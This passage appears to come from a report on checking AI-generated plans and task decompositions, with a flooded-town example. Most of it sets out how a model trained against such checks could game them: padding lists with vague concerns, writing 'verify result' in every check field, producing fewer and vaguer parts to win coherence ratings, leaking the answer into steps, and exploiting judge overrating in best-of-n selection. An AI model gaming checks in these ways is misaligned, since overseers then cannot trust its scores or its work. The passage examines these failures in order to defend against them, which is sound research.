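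For the flooded town, this suggests that the residents, the farmers upstream, the engineers and the council should each rate the concerns separately. If the engineers think a plan covers 95 per cent of what matters and the residents think it covers 40 per cent, the average of 67.5 per cent describes neither view. It would be better to report both figures and look at what the residents think is missing. The council may still decide to save the money, but it should know what the residents would lose when it decides.

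A language model can explain the consequences of each option or point out groups that nobody has consulted, but its own importance ratings are a poor substitute for asking those groups.

### When a model learns to satisfy the check

A check that works well on ordinary plans may stop working once a developer trains a model to score highly on it, because the model may learn to raise the score without improving the plan.

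The simplest way to raise coverage is to write a longer list. If a model added hundreds of vague concerns, one would probably match the residents' wish, but the council would have trouble finding it. The satellite-security benchmark also records whether each step of a plan has its "Check" field filled in. Its designers acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the check would work, so a model could get full marks on this measure by writing "verify result" every time.

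Measures of simplicity can also be misleading. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) compared ways of splitting programs into pieces so that people could check them. A simple rule produced the most pieces and the least complex ones, but did not help people effectively.

A model can also score well on coherence by producing fewer, broader parts, because vague parts are easier to call coherent. When Jiang and colleagues had a model build both of their breakdowns in a single pass, it produced about half as many parts as their full method. One model judge rated 99.1 per cent of these parts as coherent, compared with 85.7 per cent for the full method. But only 56.0 per cent of the steps accurately described what the person had done, compared with 74.9 per cent for the full method.

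Models could game other checks in similar ways. A model could pass a reconstruction test by writing the final answer into one of the steps. Two planners trained to produce a low capture-recapture estimate could learn to write the same list. A model trained to make its divided and undivided answers agree could get worse at solving the problem whole.

Even without any training, keeping the highest-scoring of several plans, as HierFlow does, favours plans that the judge happens to overrate. Generating more plans makes it more likely that the judge will rate an incomplete one as complete.

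Developers can make this harder by keeping one check out of training and using it only for evaluation. The planted-concern experiment would work for this if the researchers wrote new cases each time and scored the recommendation itself. A model might still learn to copy the whole request and every document into every brief. That could be a good solution for a small case, but in a large one it would bring back the long contexts that splitting was supposed to avoid.
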